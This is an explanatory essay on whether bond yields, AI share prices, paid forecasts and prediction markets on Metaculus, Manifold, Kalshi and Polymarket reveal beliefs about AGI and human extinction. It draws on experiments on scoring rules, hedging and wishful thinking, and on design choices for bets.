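Real interest rates are higher than they were in 2020. Many estimates of the US natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would remain once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since then. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) used four models to estimate this rate each day from government bond prices up to the end of 2025. For each kind of news, they then added up all the changes in the estimates within three-day windows.

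Around AI releases, the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government spending, taxes and borrowing accounted for about 20% of the overall rise, which the researchers think is probably an overestimate. Changes around US central bank meetings accounted for none of the rise, although they had accounted for almost all of the decline in rates before the pandemic. Christensen and Rudebusch call the recent rise a puzzle.

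Their result is in the same direction as Andrews and Farboodi's but much smaller. A fall of 0.1 points for each of 30 releases would add up to 3 points. One explanation is that three days are too few, since yields in Andrews and Farboodi's data begin to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, and some outsiders test models early. But the longer periods may also reflect other news. The two studies also measure slightly different things, because Christensen and Rudebusch remove the extra return that investors demand for the risk of holding long-term bonds.

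Officials at the US central bank disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Michael Barr, one of its governors, expects AI to increase investment and make households save less, which would push rates up. He has modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the bank's chair, expects AI to hold down costs and prices, which would let the bank keep rates lower. The bond manager PIMCO suggests in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that AI could lower rates over the next few years even if it eventually makes the economy grow faster.

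Other forces have moved interest rates enough to hide a modest change in expectations about AI. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r*?*, attributes a fall of about 5 percentage points over half a century to changes in the demand for capital and, above all, in its supply. Slower population growth and longer retirements contributed to that fall, while rising government debt may now be pushing rates up.

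Even if AI had caused the whole one-point rise since 2020, the formula would imply only about a 1% annual chance of extinction or enormous abundance, far below what many people in the AI industry expect. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*.

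### Why AI shares may cost more than their expected profits justify

Chow and colleagues think the share prices of AI companies and chipmakers are a worse guide than interest rates, though they might seem more direct. Extinction would make shares worthless, so a high price can only reflect hopes that AI will go well. Even if it does, the profits might go to a private company whose shares the public can't buy. A government might also seize the technology, or the company might have promised to give away most of its profits.

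Expectations of faster growth can even reduce share prices, because they raise the interest rate that investors use to value future profits. Suppose a company's dividends grow at the same rate as the economy forever. Its share price is 1/(*r* − *g*) times its annual dividend, which equals 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)*g*) times the dividend under the Ramsey rule. If ρ is 1% and γ is 2, the price is 33 times the dividend when growth is 2%, but only 20 times when growth is 4%. If γ is 1, the price is 100 times the dividend whatever the growth rate.

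But a share can also be worth more than its expected profits if it pays out when its owner most needs money. This is the idea behind Chen's *Hedging the Singularity*. The household in his example has a *k* of 3.2 and a 30% chance of losing income to AI. Suppose an AI company's share will be worth $200 if that happens and $50 otherwise. Its expected value is $95, but the household would pay up to $136 for it, ignoring interest. At that price the household would lose money on average, as with any insurance.

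An analyst who treated $136 as the share's expected value would conclude that the household thinks it is almost twice as likely to lose income as it actually does. Karl expects to be rich in the future where the share does well, so he would pay only $56 for it, even if he also gave that future a 30% chance. The market price depends on how much of the company people like Karl own and how much workers can afford to buy.

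Workers can't fully insure themselves against falling wages if most of the gains go to companies whose shares they can't buy. This could also raise the price of the few shares that do protect them. Those shares work as insurance only if the companies keep their profits when wages fall. Competition between AI companies, new taxes or a government takeover could leave a shareholder without wages or investment gains.

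Comparing bonds with shares can help to separate some of these expectations:

| What investors come to think more likely | Price of safe bonds | Price of AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | falls | falls |
| Abundance for almost everyone | falls | could rise or fall |
| A disaster that people survive and AI companies don't profit from | rises | probably falls |
| Lost wages and high AI profits | rises | rises |

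Andrews and Farboodi examined the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the shares of Nvidia, which supplies chips to several AI developers. Apart from brief periods early on, neither moved much differently around the model releases than around random dates. Bond prices rose, as they would if investors were insuring against lost wages, but Nvidia's shares did not show a matching rise. A small effect would be hard to detect with only 30 releases, because share prices are volatile and investors may have expected some of the releases.

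## What do paid forecasters report when they have a stake in the event?

Experimenters can pay people to forecast an event whose true chance can be calculated, such as a dice roll, and promise some of them a bonus if it happens. If the people promised a bonus give different answers from the rest, the bonus is the likely cause. Nobody can check how far bond prices depart from what bond buyers privately believe about AI, because nobody knows those beliefs.

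### How a payment can reward honesty

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which a forecaster who cares only about the expected payment does best by reporting her true probability. The most common one is the quadratic scoring rule. If the top payment is $1 and she reports a probability of *q*, she receives

1 − (1 − *q*)² if the event happens

1 − *q*² if it doesn't

In an example from *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012), a forecaster who reports 75% earns about 94 cents if the event happens and 44 cents if it doesn't. A forecaster who reports 50% earns 75 cents either way.

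If she believes the probability is *p*, her expected payment is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on her report. It is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so she earns the most on average by reporting honestly. A report that is ten points too high or too low costs her only one cent on average.

Cautious people have a reason to report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe, because a report of 50% pays the same whatever happens. Harrison and colleagues calculate that a moderately cautious person who believes an event is 70% likely would report 66%, and one who believes it is 30% likely would report 34%.

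### The best report with a stake

Now suppose the payments are small, but a dollar does the forecaster *k* times as much good if the event happens. Raising her report slightly gains her money in proportion to 1 − *q* if the event happens and costs her money in proportion to *q* if it doesn't. She should stop raising it when

*pk*(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*)*q*

This equation also sets a bettor's break-even price, so the forecaster reports the price she would pay for a bet. If all three believe the event has a 50% chance, Karl reports about 9%, the translator 67% and Ruth zero.

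If Karl answered honestly, he would receive 75 cents with or without AGI. Reporting 9% pays him 99 cents without AGI and 17 cents with it. He gives up 58 cents if AGI arrives, when money would do him a tenth as much good, and gains 24 cents if it doesn't. As with a bet, changing the size of the payment wouldn't change his best answer.

### Dice in Ouagadougou

Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested the effect of a stake on 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso. Each participant assessed 30 events that depended on the roll of two ten-sided dice and had chances between 3% and 90%. For each event, they picked one of 149 rows in a table rather than naming a probability. Each row listed what they would receive if the event happened and if it didn't. Row 30, for example, paid 1,440 CFA francs if the event happened and 3,840 if it didn't, which corresponds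 to a report of 20%. At the end of the session, a random draw selected one event for payment, and a roll of the dice determined whether it happened.

The top payment in the control group was 4,000 francs, or about $9. A second group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a new graduate's average monthly salary. A third group saw the same large sums but knew they were hypothetical and that everyone would receive a flat 3,000 francs. Two more groups were offered the control group's payments plus a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. The last two groups could also bet on the event with 2,000 francs that the experimenters gave them.

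Armantier and Treich predicted that cautious people would overstate probabilities below 50% and understate those above it. A bonus paid if the event happens should lower every answer, because people need money less when they have just won some. With the small bonus, the 50% threshold should fall to 25%, and with the large one, people should understate every probability.

| Group | Predicted crossing point | Actual crossing point | Report for a 90% event |
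|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50% | 48% | 84% |
| Ten times the payment | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Imaginary payment | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs | 25% | 43% | 79% |
| Bonus of 8,000 francs | none | 39% | 74% |
| Bet that pays double | 50% | 49% | 78% |
| Bet that pays fourfold | 25% | 40% | 73% |

The actual crossing points come from curves that Armantier and Treich fitted to the answers for the simplest events, and the last column is calculated from those curves.

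Both bonuses lowered the answers for likely events, and the larger bonus lowered them more. For the 90% event, a difference this large from the control group would occur by chance about 1% of the time with the small bonus and less than one time in a million with the large one. The large bonus cut the reported odds from about 5.2 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1, as if it had made a franc worth 0.55 times as much when the event happened.

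For unlikely events, the bonuses made no clear difference, which is a serious failure of the theory. If a participant considers only the money in the experiment and has a γ of 1, the large bonus should lower her answer from 78% to 65% for a 90% event, and from 34% to 13% for a 25% event. The real participants' answers fell by a similar amount for the 90% event, but they reported 31% or 32% for the 25% event with or without the bonus. Perhaps people don't plan around a bonus they don't expect to receive. If so, a stake would distort the answers of people who think the event improbable less than the formula implies.

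### Why larger payments made the answers worse

The highest payments produced the least accurate answers. Participants who could earn up to 40,000 francs reported a 67% chance for an event that had a 90% chance, because they cared more about making sure they received a decent sum. Armantier and Treich had expected no change because they assumed that people's caution stays the same when all the payments grow in proportion, but these participants became more cautious.

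People with imaginary payments came closest to the truth on average but made more mistakes. Among the simplest events, they put two neighbouring probabilities in the wrong order an average of 1.7 times, compared with 1.1 times in the control group. Armantier and Treich suggest that a researcher who can tolerate more random error might prefer not to pay for accuracy. That advice suits a survey of many respondents, whose random errors tend to cancel out, better than an attempt to learn what one expert thinks.

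People also gave answers closer to 50% when the event was more complicated. The control group reported a 90% event at about 84% when it depended on a number from 1 to 100, but at about 76% when they had to add the two dice together, even though the payments and the true chances were the same. One explanation is that people treat a probability they find hard to calculate as if it were unknown, and dislike relying on it. If that is right, the effect could be large for AGI, because nobody can calculate its probability the way they can for a dice roll.

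### When forecasters can also place a bet

Many forecasters can change their stake as well as their forecast. Someone who predicts AI progress, for example, can also buy shares in an AI company. The two betting groups in Ouagadougou faced a simple version of this choice. They received either two or four times what they had bet if the event happened, and lost what they had bet if it didn't.

In theory, a forecaster who bets some but not all of the money should report a probability that depends only on the bet's payout, whatever she believes. She should report 50% if the bet pays double and 25% if it pays fourfold. This is because the bet and the scoring rule both move money between the same two outcomes. Suppose the bet pays double and she is reporting 70%. She could bet a little more, lower her report a little, and end up richer whether or not the event happened. She can keep doing this until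 her report reaches 50%. Her belief then affects only how much she bets.

The participants hedged only partly. They bet more on likely events and reported lower probabilities for them than the control group did, so the scoring rule insured them against losing the bet. But their reported probabilities still rose with the true chance. They also bet some money on very unlikely events and kept some back on very likely ones, which the theory doesn't predict.

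Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, asked whether people notice opportunities to hedge when no one points them out. Their first experiment used a game in which one player decides whether to trust another. In their 2008 version, refusing to trust earned both players 10 points. Trusting earned the first player 14 if the other cooperated and 7 if they didn't. Participants also guessed how many of the nine other people in the room would cooperate, and could earn up to 15 points for accuracy. A cautious person could trust the other player but guess that few people would cooperate, so that she would earn more from the guess if people turned out to be selfish.

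Thirty students in London were paid for both tasks. Another thirty were paid for only one, chosen at random, so a gain on one task couldn't offset a loss on the other. If people were hedging, the first group should have trusted more often or made more pessimistic guesses than the second. Blanco and colleagues found no sign of either, and no hedging when they presented a similar choice as a financial investment.

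A later game made the opportunity to hedge hard to miss. Students in Copenhagen each chose A or B and earned money if they matched their partner, plus the same amount if they correctly guessed the partner's choice. Someone who chose A and guessed B was certain to receive exactly one of the two payments, while someone who chose A and guessed A would receive both or neither. A person with a risk aversion (γ) of 0.5 who considered only this money should take the safe combination unless she was at least 71% sure what her partner would do.

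This time a sizable share of players hedged, and many explained why in a questionnaire afterwards. Others understood how to hedge but preferred to gamble. A few expected their partners to hedge and changed their own choices in response. Blanco and colleagues conclude that hedging is not a major problem unless the opportunity is very prominent.

Some forecasters are more aware of their stake in AGI than others. Kokotajlo explained without prompting why winnings would be worth little to him after superintelligence. Someone answering forty questions on a website, only one of them about AGI, may never think about what a dollar would be worth to her if AGI arrived. Her answer could then be close to her belief even if her *k* is far from 1.

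### Loyalty and hope

*Betting Your Favorite to Win* (Morewedge, Tang and Larrick, 2018) found that people were very reluctant to bet against their preferred team or candidate, even though winning the bet would soften the defeat. The study covered supporters of American presidential candidates and of baseball, American football, basketball and ice hockey teams. The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters, gives the example of a free bet that pays a Boston Red Sox fan cash if the team loses and costs the fan nothing if it wins. It reports that most Americans would turn such a bet down.

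A low *k* can't easily explain that refusal, because a free bet is worth taking as long as money has any value after a defeat. Morewedge and colleagues also ruled out optimism about the result and a general dislike of hedging as explanations. They concluded that people refuse because betting against their side would conflict with seeing themselves as loyal supporters.

People known for a forecast about AI may feel a similar pressure, though the experiments didn't test this. Colbourn and Kokotajlo both said they bet partly to show they were serious. A researcher known for expecting AGI soon might not want to report 9%, even if that answer would earn her the most. She would be loyal to her forecast rather than to the outcome, which she may dread.

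Hope can affect forecasts even when people are paid for accuracy. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed people charts of an asset's past price and asked them to predict its price at a later point. They received a bonus for accuracy and a separate award, which grew with the price for some people and shrank as the price rose for others. Someone who gains from a high price has a reason to predict a low one, since the accuracy bonus would then pay out when the award was small. But people who gained from high prices made significantly higher predictions than people who gained from low ones.

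The difference was smaller when the chart left less room for doubt, but paying more for accuracy didn't reduce it. Mayraz (2013) explains this with a model in which people act as if the outcomes that benefit them are more likely, and choose sensibly given that belief. If the model is right, a better payment rule wouldn't help, because people sincerely expect the outcome they want and report that expectation honestly.

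Fear, like hope, can lead to wishful thinking. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 participants, who were less likely to identify a pattern correctly when it could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. The bias was stronger when the patterns were more ambiguous. Higher pay for accuracy reduced it only if participants could resolve the ambiguity by making more effort. Forecasters can learn more about AGI through effort but can't settle when it will arrive, so higher pay may not reduce this bias in their forecasts.

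Hope and hedging often push a forecast in opposite directions, but not for extinction:

| Forecaster | *k* | Best report for a belief of 50% | Effect of hedging | Effect of wishful thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl, who expects riches | 0.1 | 9% | lowers the report | raises it |
| The translator, who expects to lose income | 2 | 67% | raises the report | lowers it |
| Ruth, who expects extinction | 0 | 0% | lowers the report | lowers it |

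Wishful thinking would have to raise Karl's belief from 50% to 91% to cancel his hedging and make his best report 50% again. For someone with a *k* of 0.9, a rise of less than three points would be enough. So wishful thinking may matter more than hedging for people who expect AGI to change their lives only slightly, and much less than hedging for people like Karl who adjust their reports fully.

### How far the results apply to AGI

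The larger bonus in Ouagadougou was worth about $18, and participants learned whether they had won it by the end of a session that lasted about 90 minutes. Winning it would not have changed their lives much. Their answers are good evidence that a stake can shift a paid forecast, at least for likely events. But we can't infer from them how large the shift would be for a forecaster who expects AGI to multiply her income by ten, let alone one who expects it to kill her.

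The participants also seem to have treated the experiment's money as separate from their other finances. The 8,000-franc bonus was about a fifth of a new graduate's monthly pay. If someone with a γ of 1 compared it with a month's spending, her *k* would be about 0.8. The bonus should then have lowered the answer for a 90% event from 84% to about 81%, but the answer fell to 74%. People who treat payments this way may react strongly to a small bonus and overlook a much larger change in their wealth ten years later.

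An experimenter could imitate Karl's position more closely by paying for forecasts in points and making each point worth ten times as much money if the event didn't happen. Making the points worthless if it did happen would imitate Ruth's position. None of these studies did either. The tenfold design would show whether people who have been told their *k* make the full adjustment from 50% to 9%. A forecaster thinking about AGI has to work out her own *k*, and she may be unsure whether she will end up more like Karl or more like the translator.

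## Are public forecasts and markets on AGI and extinction distorted?

Users of public forecasting sites have to work out for themselves what a reward would be worth after AGI, and the rewards differ by site. Metaculus awards points, Manifold uses play money called mana, and people on Kalshi and Polymarket bet real money. Points and mana don't buy food or shares, so getting rich wouldn't make them less useful. Karl, whose *k* for dollars is 0.1, might care about his Metaculus ranking as much after AGI as before. But after extinction, points and mana would be as worthless as dollars.

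### Points on Metaculus

In November 2017, a user called jzima opened the question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* on Metaculus. It is due to settle on 2 January 2100. By October 2025, about 1,800 people had made a forecast, and their combined forecast was 1%.

A Metaculus forecaster who cared only about her score should give human extinction the lowest probability the site allows, since nobody will score her if humanity dies out. One of the site's most active users wrote that some people had joked about doing this, and hoped that they were joking. Another active user thought several were serious and cared more about feeling clever than about the harm inaccurate forecasts might do. A reader of the exchange decided to give Metaculus's extinction forecasts less weight. But neither user pointed to a forecast that someone had lowered for this reason, so the exchange shows only that forecasters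 had noticed the incentive.

The incentive is also tiny. Under the quadratic scoring rule, someone who believes the chance of extinction is 10% but reports zero gains only 1% of the top score if humanity survives, and she has to wait until 2100 to get it. One commenter put the chance that Metaculus will still exist then at 6%, the chance that a given user will be alive at 1%, and the chance that a surviving user will care at 15%. Multiplied together, these give about a one in 10,000 chance that the score ever matters to her. Honesty, habit and the pleasure of a joke probably affect her forecast more.

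People also answer questions on which they can't expect a score. In Metaculus's *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), users forecast when the last human will die. By October 2025, 71 people had answered, and the median forecast was February 2046.

In October 2024, 70 forecasters' answers to Metaculus's question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* had a median of 1% but a mean of 13.2%. If half answered 1% or less, the other half averaged at least 25%. That second half can't have been trying to maximise their scores, because a high answer loses points in every future where there is anyone left to score.

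One can also check Metaculus forecasts against each other. A set of linked questions once implied a 12% chance that the world's population would fall by more than 95% by 2100. In October 2025, forecasters on another question gave a 22% chance that humanity would go extinct within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million, a fall of about the same size. Multiplying the two gives 2.7%, well above the 1% on jzima's question.

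This gap looks like the effect of missing scores, but it disappears in a version of the linked forecasts that Metaculus weighted towards people with good records. That version implied only a 3.7% chance of such a collapse, which lowers the product to 0.8%. The comparison is rough, because the forecasts date from different years and only 44 people answered the 22% question.

### Can a score awarded after AGI motivate anyone?

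One forecaster has proposed waiting to judge hard questions until after AGI, when AI might settle them cheaply and accurately. He thought there was at least a 20% chance that contracts would stay valid for a significant time after AGI arrived. A critic replied that the chance of the reward not mattering weakens the incentive to forecast carefully. If that chance is 80%, only a fifth of the incentive remains.

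The proposer answered with an example. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone will die in a week, and someone can invest $50 now to receive $70 in two weeks. If she wasn't going to spend the $50 within the week, investing it leaves her no worse off if everyone dies, since she would never have used the money, and $20 better off if she survives. This is true even though she gets back only $35 on average.

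That is true of savings but not of effort. Metaculus users spend time researching their forecasts, and that time is gone whether or not humanity survives. The critic's tax therefore applies to them. It makes them less careful, but it doesn't make their answers too high or too low as long as the reward is equally likely to matter whichever way the question turns out. That condition fails for extinction questions, because the reward can't matter to forecasters if humanity dies out.

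Forecasters can also win admiration before a question resolves. Someone who predicted early AGI looks perceptive as soon as other forecasters move towards her date. This incentive doesn't depend on what happens after AGI, but it rewards her for predicting what other forecasters will think, and they may be wrong.

### Play money on Manifold

Manifold's users have created many markets on AI and extinction. *AI Doom Markets*, a list of them, includes a warning that many are not liquid, so a small trade can move the price a long way. One market on the list is about whether an AI that has wiped out humanity will settle the relevant markets correctly.

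One trader wrote that prices on questions such as "Will AI wipe out humanity by 2040?" behave more like opinion polls. Buyers of YES would be dead if they won, and buyers of NO can earn more mana in markets that settle sooner. If so, people who buy YES are spending mana to express a view. The price could then be above or below the average belief, depending on how many people enjoy doing that and how many will tie up mana for years to bet against them.

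Some markets are worded so that nobody needs a payment after extinction, though this doesn't shorten the wait for payment. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* resolves as "N/A" if humanity is extinct. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* depends on a poll that its creator promises to hold in 2100, asking experts, including any superintelligences, how likely an AI catastrophe should have seemed in 2023. It stood at 38%, but only 17 people had traded on it. One reader asked how it would settle if the creator was dead by then.

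Markets on when AGI will arrive are probably less distorted, because most people who expect riches from AGI have no reason to value mana, Manifold's play money, less after AGI arrives. The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets* reports that around the end of 2025, Manifold traders thought AGI was as likely to arrive before 2036 as in 2036 or later.

### What locked-up money earns

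Waiting costs more when the bet is in dollars. Suppose a contract settles in ten years and NO costs 90 cents. A buyer who wins gets $1, a gain of 11% in total, or about 1.06% a year. A safe account that pays 4% a year would turn her 90 cents into $1.33. Unless the exchange pays interest on her deposit, even someone who is certain the event won't happen should pay no more than 68 cents.

The same delay also discourages buyers of YES. A believer will pay 0.68 times her probability for YES, and a sceptic will pay 0.68 times the probability he gives to NO. Together they must deposit the full $1. If a dollar is worth the same to both of them whatever happens, they can trade only if their probabilities differ by at least 48 percentage points. For a contract that settles in one year, a difference of 4 points would be enough. An exchange that paid 4% on deposits would remove this obstacle.

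A ten-year contract on extinction would produce an even stranger price. Extinction would make the buyer's savings account as useless as her NO contract, so her beliefs about the risk don't affect how she compares 1% a year with 4%. She offers 68 cents for NO, which is equivalent to selling YES at 32 cents. Nobody who plans to hold YES offers anything for it, because *k* is 0. An observer who took the midpoint between 0 and 32 would report a 16% chance of extinction, a number that comes entirely from the interest rate.

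Kalshi lists some very long contracts. Records of its markets on Hugging Face, a site that hosts data and AI models, include one that pays if Elon Musk visits Mars before August 2099 and before he dies. In April 2026, NO cost about 87 to 90 cents. A winning NO contract bought at 90 cents would return 0.14% a year if it settled in 2099, or 0.35% a year if it settled after 30 years. The YES price of about 10 cents may therefore reflect how few people want to lend money at those rates more than it reflects Musk's chances.

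### Real money on AGI

The AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket settle much sooner, and they pay if *OpenAI says* it has achieved AGI. The cryptocurrency wallet Solflare shows Kalshi's rules in its listing *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, and they rely on OpenAI to verify the outcome. On 3 April 2026, the listing gave a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

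Polymarket's contract for 2026 also counts an announcement by an official representative of the company and allows credible news reports as evidence. Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets*, which tracks Polymarket, listed it at 16% on 27 April, close to Kalshi's price. According to Struct, only 504 people had traded the contract by 11 June, for a total of $78,000. The previous year's version attracted $358,000 from about 1,000 traders before Struct recorded NO at 99.9 cents near the end. By contrast, bets on the release of a single OpenAI model came to nearly $10 million at the end of 2025, The Information reported.

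Delayed payment already makes the 2030 price a less precise measure of belief. If a safe account pays 4% and the exchange pays nothing on deposits, someone with a *k* of 1 should buy YES at 44 cents only if she thinks the chance is above about 51%, and NO at 56 cents only if she thinks it is below 35%. Anyone in between should stay out, so the price is compatible with beliefs of both 36% and 50%. An early announcement would bring the YES payment forward and narrow this range a little. For the contract that ends in 2026, the range is only about 12% to 15%.

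A low *k* could distort the price much more. Karl would need to be 89% sure before paying 44 cents for YES, while the translator would need to be only 28% sure. But those figures assume that the announcement brings the riches or the job losses, which it may not. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive declared that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved AGI. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, wrote that the market didn't react. If OpenAI made the same claim about a similar system, a dollar would probably be worth about as much the next day, and *k* would be close to 1.

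That makes the price a better guide to whether OpenAI will announce AGI, but not to whether AGI will arrive. One trader might give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2030, and think OpenAI has a 50% chance of announcing it if it arrives and a 20% chance of claiming it if it doesn't. Another might give AGI a 50% chance, and put the chance of an announcement at 80% if it arrives and 8% if it doesn't. Both would give the contract a 44% chance of paying. Huang's declaration wouldn't settle the contract, because he doesn't speak for OpenAI.

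### Comparing paid forecasts with surveys

If payments distort forecasts, unpaid forecasters might give different answers from paid ones. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 9%, according to a trader in a Manifold market about the survey (2024).

The median on Metaculus's question about extinction within five years of AGI was 1%, compared with the researchers' 5%. A *k* of 0.19 would turn a belief of 5% into a report of 1%, but *k* is 0 for extinction, which should have produced a report of zero. The Metaculus *mean* was also higher than the researchers' mean. The questions differ too, because the researchers' question covered extremely bad outcomes that leave survivors or take longer than five years.

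Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are no easier to compare:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, April 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI | 44% before 2030 |
| Manifold, around the end of 2025 | AGI arrives | 50% by 2036 |
| Unpaid survey of up to 59 people on a forum popular with AI safety researchers | AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2033 |

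The Kalshi price is much higher than the survey's figure for 2030, although one would expect it to be lower if traders like Karl were holding it down. Karl's effect could still be present, because OpenAI can announce AGI long before AI can do nearly every job, and that difference alone could account for the gap.

The choice of forecasters matters at least as much as money. A 2022 forecasting tournament put the same questions to specialists and to "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The median specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%. The tournament's rewards can't easily explain that sixfold difference, since both groups answered the same question. An analyst who compared a market full of superforecasters with a survey of specialists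 could mistake the difference between the groups for the effect of money.

A fair test would randomly assign similar people to a paid or an unpaid group and ask both groups the same question on the same day. Payment should lower Karl's answer and raise the translator's, so the average might hardly move if a group contained both. The test would therefore also need to ask people what they expect AGI to do to them.

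### Traders who know or control the outcome

Some traders work for the company whose announcement decides the bet. OpenAI fired an employee who, according to an internal message, had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* relays this from a February 2026 WIRED report. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades. The report also mentions 77 suspicious positions in 60 cryptocurrency wallets, though good timing alone doesn't prove that a trader had inside information.

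The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accuses a Google software engineer of using confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The bets were on Google's list of the most-searched people of 2025, not on an AI model. Prosecutors say he bet on a singer whom most traders gave almost no chance of coming first, according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). A US financial regulator has also sued him, and Google has put him on leave. These are allegations, but they show how much an employee might gain from a fact that outsiders can only guess at.

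Kalshi and Polymarket used to court people with inside information because their trades made prices more accurate, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Polymarket now bans trades based on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and trades by people who can influence the outcome (VPN Central, *Google Engineer Charged Over Alleged $1.2 Million Polymarket Insider Trading Scheme*). Kalshi fined an employee of the YouTube creator MrBeast $20,000 for insider trading (Roberts 2026, *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading*).

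Manifold has had similar problems with no real money at stake. People who seemed to work in AI bet heavily on YES in one market, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, asked for the market to be removed. The market's creator hid it from public listings, but Manifold said it had no policy of deleting such markets. One participant concluded that many of the site's AI markets were "heavily insider traded".

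An insider who knows that OpenAI will make an announcement next week pushes the market price towards the right answer. But outsiders who expect to lose to insiders have a reason not to trade, which leaves fewer people to correct the price during the years when nobody knows the answer. The insider's trades also reflect the company's plans rather than anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive.

Seward & Kissel's *When Content Becomes Confidential* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the MrBeast case, distinguishes knowing an outcome in advance from controlling it. An executive who could announce AGI might buy YES at 16 cents and then announce it. She couldn't have made much money this way on Polymarket, because the contract had only about $9,000 of liquidity in June 2026, according to Struct. That is trivial compared with the effect such an announcement could have on OpenAI's business. Markets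 on release dates are more vulnerable, because the bets are much larger and delaying a release by a day or two may cost the company almost nothing.

Bets on policy can also give strangers a reason to interfere. A critic of betting on a data-centre moratorium argued that someone who stakes $100 on its passing gives herself a reason to campaign for it, but also offers $100 to anybody who can block it. While the bet is open, she can't spend that $100 on the campaign. Struct showed a Polymarket contract on an AI data-centre moratorium before 2027 at 96.9% in April 2026. If someone could have bought NO at 3.1 cents, $100 would have returned about $3,200 if no moratorium passed. That might tempt someone who could sway a single town council, but it would hardly change the plans of companies spending billions of dollars on data centres.

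## Which contract terms reduce the distortion?

A low *k* has little effect on the contracts that pay if OpenAI announces AGI, because an announcement could come while money is still as useful as it was before. People designing their own bets can seek the same advantage by choosing an event that happens earlier or is easier to survive, or by changing what the winner receives.

### Betting on an earlier milestone

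In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested a bet to Grilo, who had been offering to bet against early AGI. Grilo would pay Greenblatt $50,000 immediately, and Greenblatt would pay back $75,000 if AI couldn't do the work of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. They would judge AI against the job as it was in 2025, since engineers might later move on to whatever AI couldn't do. Greenblatt wanted a milestone that would come before it was too late for people to intervene.

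To set the repayment, he multiplied the $50,000 by 1.2 and added five and a half years' interest at 4.5%. He would therefore break even if he gave the milestone a chance of 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17%. (The exact sum is about $76,000. Rounding it down to $75,000 lowers the break-even chance to 15%.)

Grilo said $50,000 was too much of his savings. He also expected shares to return perhaps 10% a year, which would turn $50,000 into about $84,000 by 2031. On that forecast, he would do better buying shares even if he were certain to win the bet.

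But the two men also disagreed more about the milestone's consequences than about the milestone itself. Grilo expected AI to automate most software engineering by 2031 but doubted that explosive economic growth would follow. Suppose two people both give a milestone an 80% chance, but one thinks transformative AI would then follow with a probability of 50% and the other thinks 1%. If transformative AI can't arrive without the milestone, they give it overall chances of 40% and 0.8%. They still have no reason to bet against each other on the milestone, because they agree on its probability.

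As Grilo pointed out, Greenblatt didn't need an early milestone to profit from the bet, because he would already have the money. An early milestone matters more in an ordinary bet, where the winner collects afterwards. Suppose Ruth earns $50,000 a year, has savings of $100,000 and has a γ of 1. She expects to live two more years if the milestone arrives and twenty if it doesn't, so she would spend $100,000 a year in the first case and $55,000 in the second. Her *k* for the milestone is therefore 0.55, and if she gives it a 50% chance, she will pay 35 cents for a contract on it. That is much closer to her belief than the zero she would pay for a contract on extinction, but it is still lower because she would have little time left to spend the payment.

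A donor to AI safety might have a *k* above 1, because winnings paid at the milestone would be unusually valuable if it marked the start of the last two years in which grants could make a difference.

### Seven milestones in 2022

An earlier bet shows how a milestone can arrive without settling the argument behind it. In April 2022, a forum post gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded by betting that no more than one of these things would happen by a given date:

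- AI scores above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.
- A company trains a model using more than 10^30 calculations or $1 billion worth of hardware.
- AI solves more than 90% of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test.
- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
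- A robot washes dishes and puts them away reliably at about human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving cars make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

One person bet $500 against their $500 that at least two would happen by the start of 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 that at least two would happen by the start of 2030, so he needed to be more than 75% sure to expect a profit.

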